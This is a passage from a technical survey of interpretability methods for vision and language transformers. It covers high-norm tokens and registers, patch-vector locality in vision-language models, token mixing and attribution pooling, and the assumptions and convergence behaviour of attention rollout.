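The high-norm vectors have lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. They classify aircraft and cars nearly as accurately as [CLS], which scores 87.3% and 91.5%. Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their positions as working memory. In the ImageNet row, the vector of one randomly chosen ordinary patch also predicts the class of the image about two times in three, so mixing occurs outside the outliers too. A probe can establish only that information is present in a readable form, and testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention.

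Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network other places to store this memory. They added a few extra tokens, called *registers*, to the input and discarded them at the end. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patches. On the aircraft test, a register scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% of the outliers in a comparable model without registers, while ordinary patches stayed at about 15%. The memory had moved to the registers, and the remaining patches held about as much local information as before. With registers, a method that finds objects from DINOv2's internal vectors improved from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on one standard dataset. The same method got slightly worse, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, an open version of a model that learns to match images with captions.

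Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these experiments on more models. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 but found that size is a poor predictor of high-norm tokens in other models. DeiT3-S, a small model trained on labels, has them, and the base version of OpenCLIP has at least as many as a much larger version. The probe results were also mixed. In OpenCLIP's base model, probes identified the image class more accurately from high-norm vectors than from ordinary ones (69.5% against 59.2%), but they also identified the patch's exact position at least as accurately. In PVT-b2, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages as a convolutional network does, probes identified the class less accurately from high-norm vectors.

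Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguished attention maps from norm maps, which the earlier work had treated as one. An attention map shows how much weight [CLS] puts on each patch, while a norm map shows how long each patch's vector is. The two look almost identical in the largest DINOv2, but in the next size down, a patch can dominate the attention map even though its norm is ordinary. Neither quantity measures what a patch contributes, because an attention head copies a transformed version of the vector, and the transformation can remove the part that made it long. Darcet and colleagues saw signs of this in OpenCLIP, where the outliers were clear in the vectors that determine attention weights but absent from the vectors that the heads copy.

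### Moving an outlier to another patch

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the neurons that create the outliers and used them to move the outliers to other patches. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high norms appear after the MLP in layer 6, and fewer than ten of that layer's neurons are consistently very active at those positions. The researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appeared at the chosen patch, and attention from [CLS] shifted there. They also used this method to arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

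The outliers therefore don't have to be at positions with any particular image content, but the network does need them somewhere. When Jiang and colleagues set these neurons to zero at every position, ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. When they instead moved the outliers to an extra, untrained token, accuracy stayed the same. This *test-time register* works on models that are already trained, and for DINOv2 it improved object discovery nearly as much as registers present during training.

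Placing an outlier on a patch also erases the patch's local information. The original CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written the name of another object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the written words, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Blanking out the words in the image itself reduced it to 7.6%. The content of the overwritten patches evidently did not survive elsewhere in a form that still affected the answer.

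### Clean attention maps

With registers, DINOv2's attention maps lose their specks and fit the objects well. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, asked whether the clean maps still explain how [CLS] gets its final vector. In the last attention layer, this vector receives

o = Σ_patches a_i v_i + Σ_registers a_j v_j,

where each a is an attention weight and each v a copied vector. A map of the patches shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese cut off one sum at a time and compared the results with the full output. In the small and base models, the patches alone reproduced it almost perfectly. In the giant model, with 1.1 billion parameters, the registers alone came closer. For one image with a clean map, the patch sum had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors were practically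 at right angles. That image is an extreme case, but classifiers that had to rely on the patch sum also did poorly in both of the larger models.

The giant model without registers has the same problem for a different reason. Its [CLS] vector is already close to its final value before the last layer, and the residual connection carries it forward, so the patches in that layer make only small corrections to it. These experiments concern the last layer. Registers start out the same for every image, so any information they hold about a particular image must have come from its patches in earlier layers. The clean map omits that transfer, and combining attention across layers, as attention rollout does, is one way to try to recover it.

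Lappe and Giese also resolved a dispute about whether high-norm tokens carry any information about the image. In the giant model, the longest register looks constant, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, because a few enormous coordinates dominate the calculation. The network rescales those coordinates before attention, and the smaller ones can still differ from image to image. Norms and cosine similarities combine all the coordinates of a vector, so they can miss these differences.

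Removing the high-norm tokens does not make every patch vector local. In the study by Shi and colleagues, registers left the share of top patches inside the object's box about where it was, at 41.5%. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UniRefiner*, use a wider definition, counting a patch token as spurious whenever its vector fails to describe its own location. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind | Content of the vector | Test |
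|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Nearly the same in every image | It closely resembles some vector from an unrelated image |
| Global proxy | The scene as a whole | After joining the image to an unrelated one, it resembles vectors in the other half, but none from the unrelated image on its own |
| Attention hijackee | A more distinctive patch elsewhere | Other positions pay it little attention, on average over the layers |

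By these tests, over 40% of the patch tokens in EVA-CLIP-8B, a very large image model, are spurious. The figure depends on the chosen thresholds, and the test for hijackees is indirect, because a vector that correctly describes a patch of plain sky could also get little attention. Fine-tuning the model to push the suspect content into registers gave better evidence. A linear model that labels every region of an image from the patch vectors then improved from 42.5% to 51.9% on a standard overlap score. Marouani and colleagues got a smaller gain, from 64.5 to 65.6 on average over three datasets, by giving [CLS] and the patches separate normalisation layers. Their model already had a different safeguard against high norms, so some conflict between the two roles had remained.

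### Where an SAE feature peaks and what drives it

Researchers can also confuse where a learned feature is active with what activates it. When they train a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors, they usually name each latent by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found latents in CLIP ViT-L/14 that can't be sensibly named this way. One latent, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but they traced this activation to a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

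Their tracing method, AttnLRP, starts from the latent's value at one position and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to give each input patch a share. Han and colleagues call the resulting map the latent's effective receptive field. The bell curves in the previous section show a cell's sensitivity averaged over many images, whereas this map describes one latent in one image.

They checked the maps with an insertion test, which adds patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance and measures how quickly the latent's activation returns. AttnLRP's order restored the activation faster than the orders given by the latent's own activation and by three other attribution methods. They then inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose peaks did not match their maps. Before layer 9 there were few such latents, all active only at [CLS], which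 has no position in the image. The share was highest at layer 22, at about 14%, and the mismatched latents there included some for abstract ideas such as "three".

The insertion test is good evidence that peak activation is a poor guide to causes. It is weaker evidence that the AttnLRP maps are right, because ranking patches by activation is a weak baseline. AttnLRP is itself an attribution method with its own rules for dividing credit. Those rules matter for "Despair", which according to Han and colleagues fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. It resembles the product x1·x2 from the first section, so "the pills drive it" is at best incomplete, because it leaves out the face.

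The blank image is also a problem. The model never saw nearly empty pictures in training, and high-norm tokens tend to form in uniform patches, so the network may move information around differently than it does in a photograph. A more natural test would paint over the pills with plausible floor, leave the rest of the photograph alone and see whether the activation disappears. The follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), more cautiously calls the method "concept-anchored" rather than "causal" explanation and describes the insertion test as a proxy. Its maps for "three" are still persuasive. They mark three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, while the activation peaks fall in seemingly arbitrary places.

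The 14% figure is rough. Even if the 100 latents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 22%. They may not be typical, because they were the first 100 in a type of autoencoder that tends to put its most general latents first. The judges also compared each peak with an AttnLRP map, so an error in the map could make a local latent look non-local, or the reverse.

### Patch vectors that stay local

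Han and colleagues' count also means that most latents, even at layer 22, peaked where their evidence was. Studies of vision-language models, which pass patch vectors from an image encoder to a language model, give stronger evidence of locality because they intervene on the vectors. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA 1.5, which receives 576 patch vectors from CLIP. They selected images in which the model recognised a small object until they covered it with noise. Then they left the image intact and replaced some of the patch vectors with an average vector, which is closer to what the language model normally receives than a blank one would be.

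Replacing the roughly 13 vectors at the object's own positions removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Also replacing those in the ring of adjacent patches, for a total of 33 vectors, raised this to 72%. Replacing 40 random vectors removed it from 2%, and replacing the high-norm vectors, about three per image, removed it from 5%. The language model evidently gets most of its information about an object from the vectors at the object's positions and their immediate neighbours, and very little from the high-norm vectors.

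In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) extended the test to newer models and to a second task, drawing a box around the object. To exclude objects that the models could guess from context, they kept only those that the models failed to identify after an inpainting program had replaced them with plausible background.

| Vectors replaced | LLaVA 7B, box | LLaVA 7B, name | InternVL-3.5, box | InternVL-3.5, name |
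|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| On the object | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Random, similar number | 35.1% | 56.6% | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| High-norm | 35.1% | 59.5% | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Some information about an object does move to positions outside it. InternVL-3.5 still names a third of the objects after losing the vectors on them, although it had failed to identify those objects when their pixels were removed. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, 23% of the descriptions still mentioned the object after the vectors on it and on two rings of neighbouring patches were replaced. A heatmap of these vectors would usually mark the right object, but its edges could be off by a patch or more.

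Even within an object, a vector need not describe its exact patch. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the vectors inside each object's outline, LLaVA 7B drew bounding boxes as accurately as before, but InternVL-3.5's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 37.7%. The shuffling did not affect how well either model named the objects.

Other researchers have tried to read patch vectors directly by converting them into words with the language model's output layer. Neo and colleagues found that, in the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the positions on a large object gave the correct word for it. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that background positions rarely produce object names and mostly produce generic function words, as they should if each vector describes its own patch. But the method is weak, because over all positions and the whole vocabulary, the top word matched an object in the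 image only 2% of the time. We can therefore infer little about what a vector contains from the absence of a word.

Neo and colleagues also found number words at background positions, possibly a count of the objects in the picture. Replacing the vectors at those positions did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared. They suspect that the language model produced the numbers itself, which would mean that the patch vectors from the image encoder never contained them. Most of the evidence for local vectors comes from questions about objects that cover 2–4% of an image and have a definite location. A count or a mood depends on several places at once, so the position of a peak is least informative for such properties.

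## Token scores when each position holds a mixture of tokens

Explanations of language models usually colour the words of a text by importance. Many of the scores behind the colours belong to positions. A method measures how much the vector at position 8 in some layer affects the output, then colours the eighth word. This inference has three premises:

1. The vector at position i in layer l influenced the output.
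2. The part of the vector that had this influence came from the token at position i.
3. That token stands for the word on the page.

Replacing the vector and observing the output can establish the first premise. The second is certain only before the first attention layer. After that, attention may have added information from any position it has access to, which in most text generators means any earlier one. *NormXLogit* (2024) assumes the second premise when it treats the logits, the scores from a model's output layer, as "a direct reflection of each token's contribution". The third premise fails when the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a word into pieces.

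Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied short stories in which the premise fails. One character hates parties and another loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text breaks off at "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited" if the story began with "John hates parties,". Three questions about such a story have different answers and need different experiments:

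| Question | Experiment | Answer for the story |
|---|---|---|
| Which input token influenced the output? | Change the word and run the whole network again | "hates" |
| Which position carried the information at a given layer? | Replace the vector at that position in that layer | Partly the comma after "parties" |
| What was the information? | Find out which inputs the vector distinguishes | Whether John likes parties |

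A map of position scores from a middle layer would highlight the comma, and a reader might conclude that the model was reacting to punctuation.

### How much of a vector comes from its own token

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, an early Google model that reads a text in both directions at once. Their method, *hidden token attribution*, applies a gradient to a vector inside the network instead of to the final output. Let x_i be the input vector at position i, and e_j the vector at position j after some layer. The derivative ∂e_j/∂x_i describes how e_j responds to small changes in x_i. The contribution of token i to that vector is

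c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖,

so the contributions to any one vector add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues computed them for 408 texts with an average length of 58 tokens.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 (the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median contribution of a position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where some other token contributes more | 0% | 18% | 30% |

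Most of the rest comes from nearby words. On average, the closest neighbours contribute most in every layer, although distant words gain influence in later layers. The exception is the [CLS] token, which draws mainly on the words around the boundary between a text's two sentences, probably because BERT was also trained to judge whether the second sentence follows the first.

The same researchers then tested whether they could identify each position's input token from its hidden vector. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the hidden vectors back to the input vectors, applied it to texts not used in training, and picked the most similar input vector from the same text. In the last layer, this gave the right token 93% of the time. If another token contributes more at 30% of positions and identification fails at only 7%, then at least 23% of positions have an input token that can be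 identified even though it is not the main contributor.

The two results are compatible because identifying a token requires much less than a majority share. The identity test only involves choosing among about 58 candidates, and 10.7% is six times the share each token would have if all contributed equally. A vector can also preserve a minor contributor exactly. Suppose two tokens are single numbers, a and b, and the hidden vector is (a, 9b). The gradient norms are 1 and 9, so a contributes only 10%, but it can be read exactly from the first coordinate. If the next layer uses only that coordinate, b does not affect that layer's output, despite contributing 90% of the hidden vector by this measure.

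A gradient-based contribution therefore measures how strongly the vector would respond to a slight change in each input, relative to the others, not each input's share of the vector's content. It is a misreading of the experiment to say that only 10.7% of the vector is about its own word. The response can also be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. Suppose the hidden value is tanh(10a) + b, where tanh levels off at −1 and 1. At a = 1, the slope with respect to a is less than one millionth, but changing a to −1 would lower the value by 2.

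The 93% could in principle reflect position rather than word identity, because BERT's input vectors include a code for position that the linear map could use to find the right slot. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, so position is unlikely to explain most of the result. BERT was also trained to fill in hidden words, which encourages its last layer to keep each position's own word. Training a model to predict the next word encourages this less.

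### Sentiment at commas and names at their last piece

Tigges and colleagues tested the party stories on the open model Pythia-2.8b. They replaced the vectors that attention heads copy from certain positions with those from a story in which the characters' preferences were reversed. They kept all attention weights fixed so that the model could not respond by attending elsewhere. Replacing the vectors for the phrases about parties, but not for their commas, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Replacing only those for the commas reduced it by 37%, and replacing both reduced it by 75%.

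The positions that end a clause become more important as more text follows them. Tigges and colleagues tested this by putting irrelevant sentences after each preference. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases with no added text, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 added tokens.

Tigges and colleagues found a similar but weaker result in real film reviews, where nobody had arranged for commas to follow emotional phrases. They selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, then erased the activation vectors' components along a direction they had already found to track sentiment. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they did this at every position, and to 82% when they did it only at commas. They conclude that nearly half of the ability that depends on this direction passes through commas. The proportion is smaller, but still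 substantial at about a quarter, when measured by the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", which fell by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second.

A word's own position can also come to represent a phrase. In GPT-2 small, the vector at "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" starts on the negative side of the sentiment direction and moves to the positive side within a few layers. Across 27 examples of negation, the sign flipped in 78–100%, depending on how the researchers found the direction. A layer 10 score for the "doubt" position is therefore a score for the phrase "don't doubt".

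The name "Space Needle" spans several tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "Space" can't contain anything specific to the tower, because "Needle" comes later and the text might equally have continued with "Jam" or "Station". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) recounts that Meng and colleagues found that facts about the tower concentrate at the last token of its name, "le". A map that coloured tokens by where these facts concentrate would therefore highlight "le", which has no meaning on its own.

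*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found the same pattern for ordinary English words of two to six pieces in twelve language models. A few attention heads send a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last one, where an MLP combines it with the last piece's own vector. Pieces in the middle of a word act as relays. This assembly happens mostly in the first 6–30% of the layers, which is consistent with *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which found that early attention goes disproportionately to the previous few positions.

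Mixing also extends beyond neighbouring words. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, gave Llama-2 7B statements about invented creatures, such as "Lempuses are tumpuses". They trained small networks to decide from the vectors at two names whether the text had linked the names, denied a link or said nothing about one. Because the creatures are invented, the model could only have learned the links from the text. The vectors already contained much of this information after the first attention layer, and the networks' accuracy peaked around blocks 10–15 of 32. A linear classifier failed at the same task, so a researcher using only linear probes could have concluded that the vectors were unmixed.

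### Punctuation in newer models

The evidence for punctuation is less consistent. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single position. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. This supports the idea that minor tokens carry context, but like the probes in the previous section, it doesn't show whether the model uses that context.

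To test whether models use the context stored at such tokens, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the text. Removing punctuation lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.7–1.4 points on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 2.9–5.1 points on a test with long documents. The larger loss on long documents would be expected if punctuation stores context. But deleting a comma changes the input, and the comma also helps the model parse the sentence. Without the comma, the model might also have stored the same context at the next word. Only replacing the comma's vector, as Tigges and colleagues did, shows what the position was carrying.

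In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In each layer, they set either the vectors at full stops and question marks or all the other vectors to zero. They called punctuation necessary if accuracy collapsed without its vectors, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high with only those vectors. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and in no layer of a Gemma model.

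In GPT-2, the question mark alone was sufficient from layer 7 on, which may simply reflect its position. The example question ends with that mark, and models of this kind normally produce their answer from the last position, so the information has to be there by the late layers. The full stops are a better test. Swapping the first full stop's vector for one from another text carried over that text's facts best at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, with about 60% success in DeepSeek, but had almost no effect in Gemma. Only some models therefore seem to store information at punctuation, and the experiments cover only fairly small models.

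### A head that learns about a digit it does not attend to

In all these cases, attention copied information from one position to another, so following the attention weights might recover the source. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, found a case where this fails even in the first layer. They define the information in a vector by the set of inputs that produce nearly the same vector. If these inputs all have John as their subject but differ in everything else, the vector encodes "the subject is John". To find these inputs, they train a decoder to propose candidates, run each one through the original network and keep those whose vectors are close enough.

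They applied the method to a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. The first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens digits add up to at least 10. In one example, a head at the equals sign attended almost entirely to one tens digit, an 8. But all the inputs that gave nearly the same output had another tens digit of at least 4, which guarantees a carry. When the researchers wrote inputs with smaller digits in that place, the head's output changed a lot.

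The information came through the attention weights. A head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each of the others. If the second digit had been small, its key would have led the head to give it some attention, and the output would have been a mixture. An output almost entirely from the 8 therefore implies that the second digit was not small. An attention map gives the second digit almost no credit, and a gradient would probably give it little too, because small changes barely affect the attention weights when one of them is close to 1.

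Another of their models shows why knowing the source position isn't enough to tell what information is copied from it. The model counts how often a given letter occurs in a string and writes the count after a colon. In the second layer, the colon attends only to the position of the letter in question. Its vector receives the count and very little information about which letter the model counted, although the attention pattern suggests that it copies the letter.

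### From a vector of scores to one number

Attribution to the input avoids the mixing problem because each position there still holds only its own token. But each token enters the network as a vector, its *embedding*, so a gradient method returns hundreds of scores per token, one for each coordinate. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to pool them: the norm of the gradient, the sum of its coordinates, and the dot product of gradient and embedding, which multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that earlier studies had used either the norm or the mean, and compares the norm with the mean, which ranks tokens in the same order as the sum.

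The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two tokens both have the embedding (1, 1, 1), with gradients (3, −3, 0.1) and (1, 1, 0). The products of gradient and input then equal the gradients.

| Pooling rule | First token | Second token | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 2 | Second token |
| Norm | 4.24 | 1.41 | First token |

The sum estimates how much the output would change if the token's embedding became zero, treating the network as linear. For the first token, the effects of the first two coordinates cancel, so removing the embedding would change little. The norm of the gradient, which here equals the norm of the products, measures how steeply the output would change if the embedding moved in its most sensitive direction. The first token's small sum and large norm are both correct, because the output is sensitive to small changes in the embedding even though removing it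 would hardly matter.

Another problem with the norm of the products is that it depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees and rotate the network's weights to match, the network computes exactly the same function. Both embeddings become (1.41, 0, 1). The gradients become (0, −4.24, 0.1) and (1.41, 0, 0), and the products become (0, 0, 0.1) and (2, 0, 0). The norms of the products are now 0.1 and 2, so the second token ranks first. The sums and the gradient norms have not changed. As the first section explained, the residual stream has no preferred axes, so a ranking that depends on them gives little information about the network.

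A norm also discards the sign, so it doesn't show whether a word supports a prediction or counts against it. Brunner and colleagues used norms because they wanted the size of each token's effect on a hidden vector, and they recommend the dot product for explaining a decision. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) measured only each word's effect on the length of a hidden vector. This could miss a word that changes the vector's direction without changing its length, but in those experiments the results were nearly identical to those for the whole vector.

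*VISTA* (2026) reports three scores per token, on the grounds that one is insufficient. It calculates them by adding up the embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt and then removing one token, which changes the sum by that token's embedding. The sum is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so the scores cannot reflect anything the network does with word order.

### Word pieces and longer texts

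The next step combines the scores of several tokens into one score for a word or a document. Suppose a rare word consists of three tokens with scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and a common word is a single token with a score of 0.5. The rare word ranks first by sum (1.0) and by maximum (0.8), but second by average (0.33).

If the scores are shares of a total, as in additive attribution, adding the pieces' scores is the consistent way to score a word, because it preserves the total. If the scores come from deleting one piece at a time and every piece is essential to the word, adding them counts the same loss several times, as with the product of two inputs in the first section. Deleting the whole word at once avoids this, and it also avoids turning the remaining pieces into a different word. For scores from middle layers, averaging over the pieces can make an important word look minor, because the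 network has already gathered the word's meaning at the last piece.

The choice of pooling method can determine whether a study finds a statistically significant result. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), which is about tokenization rather than attribution, gives a text a penalty for each word that the tokenizer splits badly, combines the penalties into one score, and tests whether that score is related to a model's performance. For a Phi model on one dataset, the relation was significant when the score was the largest penalty (p = 0.040) but not when it was the average (p = 0.746). For a Mistral model on the same dataset, the relation was significant with the average (p = 0.040) but not with the sum (p = 0.110).

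*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a larger effect for methods that look for the training documents behind a model's output. These methods usually score a document by combining the scores of all its tokens, so many irrelevant tokens can outweigh a few informative ones. In one test, keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall, the share of relevant documents found, to 0.30. Combining this with a different loss function, which gives important tokens larger gradients, raised it to 1.00. In another test with the new loss, using ten tokens instead of all changed the result by at most six points in either direction. The best way to combine token scores probably depends on how widely the evidence is spread through a document.

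Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state how they grouped the inputs, because scores for tokens, words and larger units can't be compared directly without that information.

### Scoring phrases and sentences

Sometimes no way of pooling token scores gives a sensible answer, because the meaning depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose a sentiment model gives a review containing "not good" a score of −2. The score is 2 without "not", 0 without "good" and 0 without either word. Deleting "not" raises the score by 4 and deleting "good" raises it by 2, so the words' separate effects add up to −6, although the phrase as a whole contributes −2. Shapley values do add up to −2, but they assign −2 to "not" and 0 to "good", and a reader might take the zero to mean that the model ignored "good". It is simpler to report that the phrase "not good" lowered the score by 2, which requires no rule for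 dividing the credit between the words.

A larger unit can also include both the source of information and the place where the network stores it. In the party stories, patching the words alone or the commas alone captured only half of the effect, while patching the clause with its comma captured both halves. This works only if the information is stored inside the unit. Tigges and colleagues found that some heads later copy the character's attitude to the position of the repeated name near the end of the story, far outside the original clause.

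The case for sentences is especially strong in reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, Llama-2 7B had to decide whether Max is bright. It wrote one short sentence per step. It repeated from the question that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and inferred that Max is a tumpus. It then added that tumpuses are bright and concluded that Max is bright. Each sentence makes a claim that a later one can use, whereas a score for "a" or "tump" is hard to relate to the argument. Chauhan and colleagues cite a sentence-level analysis by Bogdan and colleagues (2025), which found that a small part of a trace has a disproportionate influence on the rest.

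Sentences in a trace often repeat information available elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues found several attention heads writing the same answer in parallel. Some collected it from the question, some from sentences the model had just written, and some from worked examples earlier in the prompt. Deleting one sentence from the trace might leave the answer unchanged even though some heads had read it, because other heads still get the same word from the question. To detect this, a researcher would have to delete the sentence both alone and together with the matching text in the question.

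The sources that Dutta and colleagues identified are somewhat doubtful. The team traced them by following attention back to positions that hold the answer word, and checked the content by converting vectors into words with the output layer. Huang and colleagues warn that this conversion is unreliable for heads whose output goes to other heads. In the first section's task of finding the right name in a sentence, the conversion revealed the expected name in 99.5% of cases for a head that writes directly to the output. For six heads that work through other heads, the name was among the 30 most strongly promoted or suppressed tokens in at most 27% of cases, and for four of the six it never was.

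## Attention rollout

After the first layer, an attention weight on position 8 is a weight on a mixture of tokens. *Attention rollout* estimates what the mixture contains by following the attention weights back through every layer to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it together with a variant called *attention flow*.

Rollout treats each layer as a mixing step. Let A be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, so that row i lists the weights with which position i reads from every position. The residual connection also carries each position's own vector forward unchanged. Abnar and Zuidema therefore replace A with

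Â = 0.5A + 0.5I,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then multiply the layers together:

R_l = Â_l · R_(l−1), with R_0 = I.

Entry (i, j) of R_l is the estimated share of position i's vector that came from input token j. It is the sum, over all paths from token j to position i, of the product of the weights along each path. For a classifier, the explanation is the [CLS] row of the last matrix.

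Suppose a text has two tokens, each of which attends mainly to the other in every layer:

A = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.8, 0.2]], so Â = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]].

Two layers give R_2 = [[0.52, 0.48], [0.48, 0.52]]. The first 0.52 is the sum of the weights of two paths, one that stays at position 1 (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and one that moves to position 2 and back (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. For each token separately, it computes the largest amount that could flow between the token and the position, so the narrowest pipe limits each path. In the example, position 1 gets 1.0 from the first token and 0.8 from the second. These add up to more than 1 because each calculation uses the full capacity of the network. Flow scores can therefore rank tokens, but they are not shares of a total. They also take much longer to compute, because the running time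 grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

### The assumptions

If rollout were an exact description, the final vectors would be R times the input vectors. That requires four simplifications:

- **Heads can be averaged.** Multiplying averaged matrices gives equal weight to every pairing of a head in one layer with a head in the next. In a real network, a head may read only what one particular earlier head wrote.
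- **Attention and the residual path each carry half.** The real proportion depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors, and it can differ between layers and positions.
- **Value vectors, MLPs and normalisation can be ignored.** Rollout uses the weights in the sum Σ_j A_ij v_j but not the vectors v_j.
- **Influence is never negative.** Attention weights are at least zero, so no token can count against a prediction or cancel another token.

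Under the third assumption, rollout can give credit to a token that contributes nothing. Suppose a head at position 8 has weight 0.9 on position 3, whose value vector is zero, and weight 0.1 on position 8. The head adds only 0.1·v_8 to the stream, but rollout still assigns 0.45 to position 3 in that layer.

Rollout also does not use the network's output. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it gives the same map whether we want to explain the network's answer of "dog" or its high score for "cat".

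### Agreement with token removal

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores in the [CLS] row.

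| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 (the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention. But raw attention in layer 1, where each position still holds only its own token, does about as well as either. The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column comes from a single entry, the weight of [CLS] on itself. For one layer, rollout halves every weight in the [CLS] row and then adds 0.5 to that entry, so the ranking of the words doesn't change. These correlations evidently depend a lot on how a method treats special tokens.

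When Abnar and Zuidema used input gradients as the reference, the last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. When they repeated this on 100 sentences with DistilBERT, a pre-trained model they had fine-tuned for sentiment, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Depth can't explain the difference, because both models have six layers. The verb task may be unusually easy to explain, since one word usually determines the answer.

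### Rows that become equal

Each row of Â_l · R_(l−1) is a weighted average of the rows of R_(l−1), and averaging brings the rows closer together. In the two-token example, corresponding entries of the two rows differ by 0.2 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 0.008 after three, whatever the tokens are.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this convergence with the Dobrushin coefficient,

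κ(R) = ½ · max_(i,k) Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|.

The coefficient κ is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two positions have no source in common. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. Biccari and colleagues prove that when κ is small, every row is close to the average row. The average row can be uneven, so a converged map can still have bright spots. In rollout's model, these mark the tokens that all positions draw on, not those that matter to [CLS] in particular. Biccari and colleagues also point out that convergence alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

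The residual connection usually slows the convergence. For a single layer, κ(Â) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A)). Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, proved that the two sides are equal exactly when, for some pair of tokens whose rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. The two-token example violates this condition. There κ(A) is 0.6, so the bound is 0.8, but κ(Â) is only 0.2, because each token attends mostly to the other and adding the diagonal makes their rows more similar. The condition often holds in trained models. It held for practically every input in every layer among the patches of DINOv2 and the words in DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

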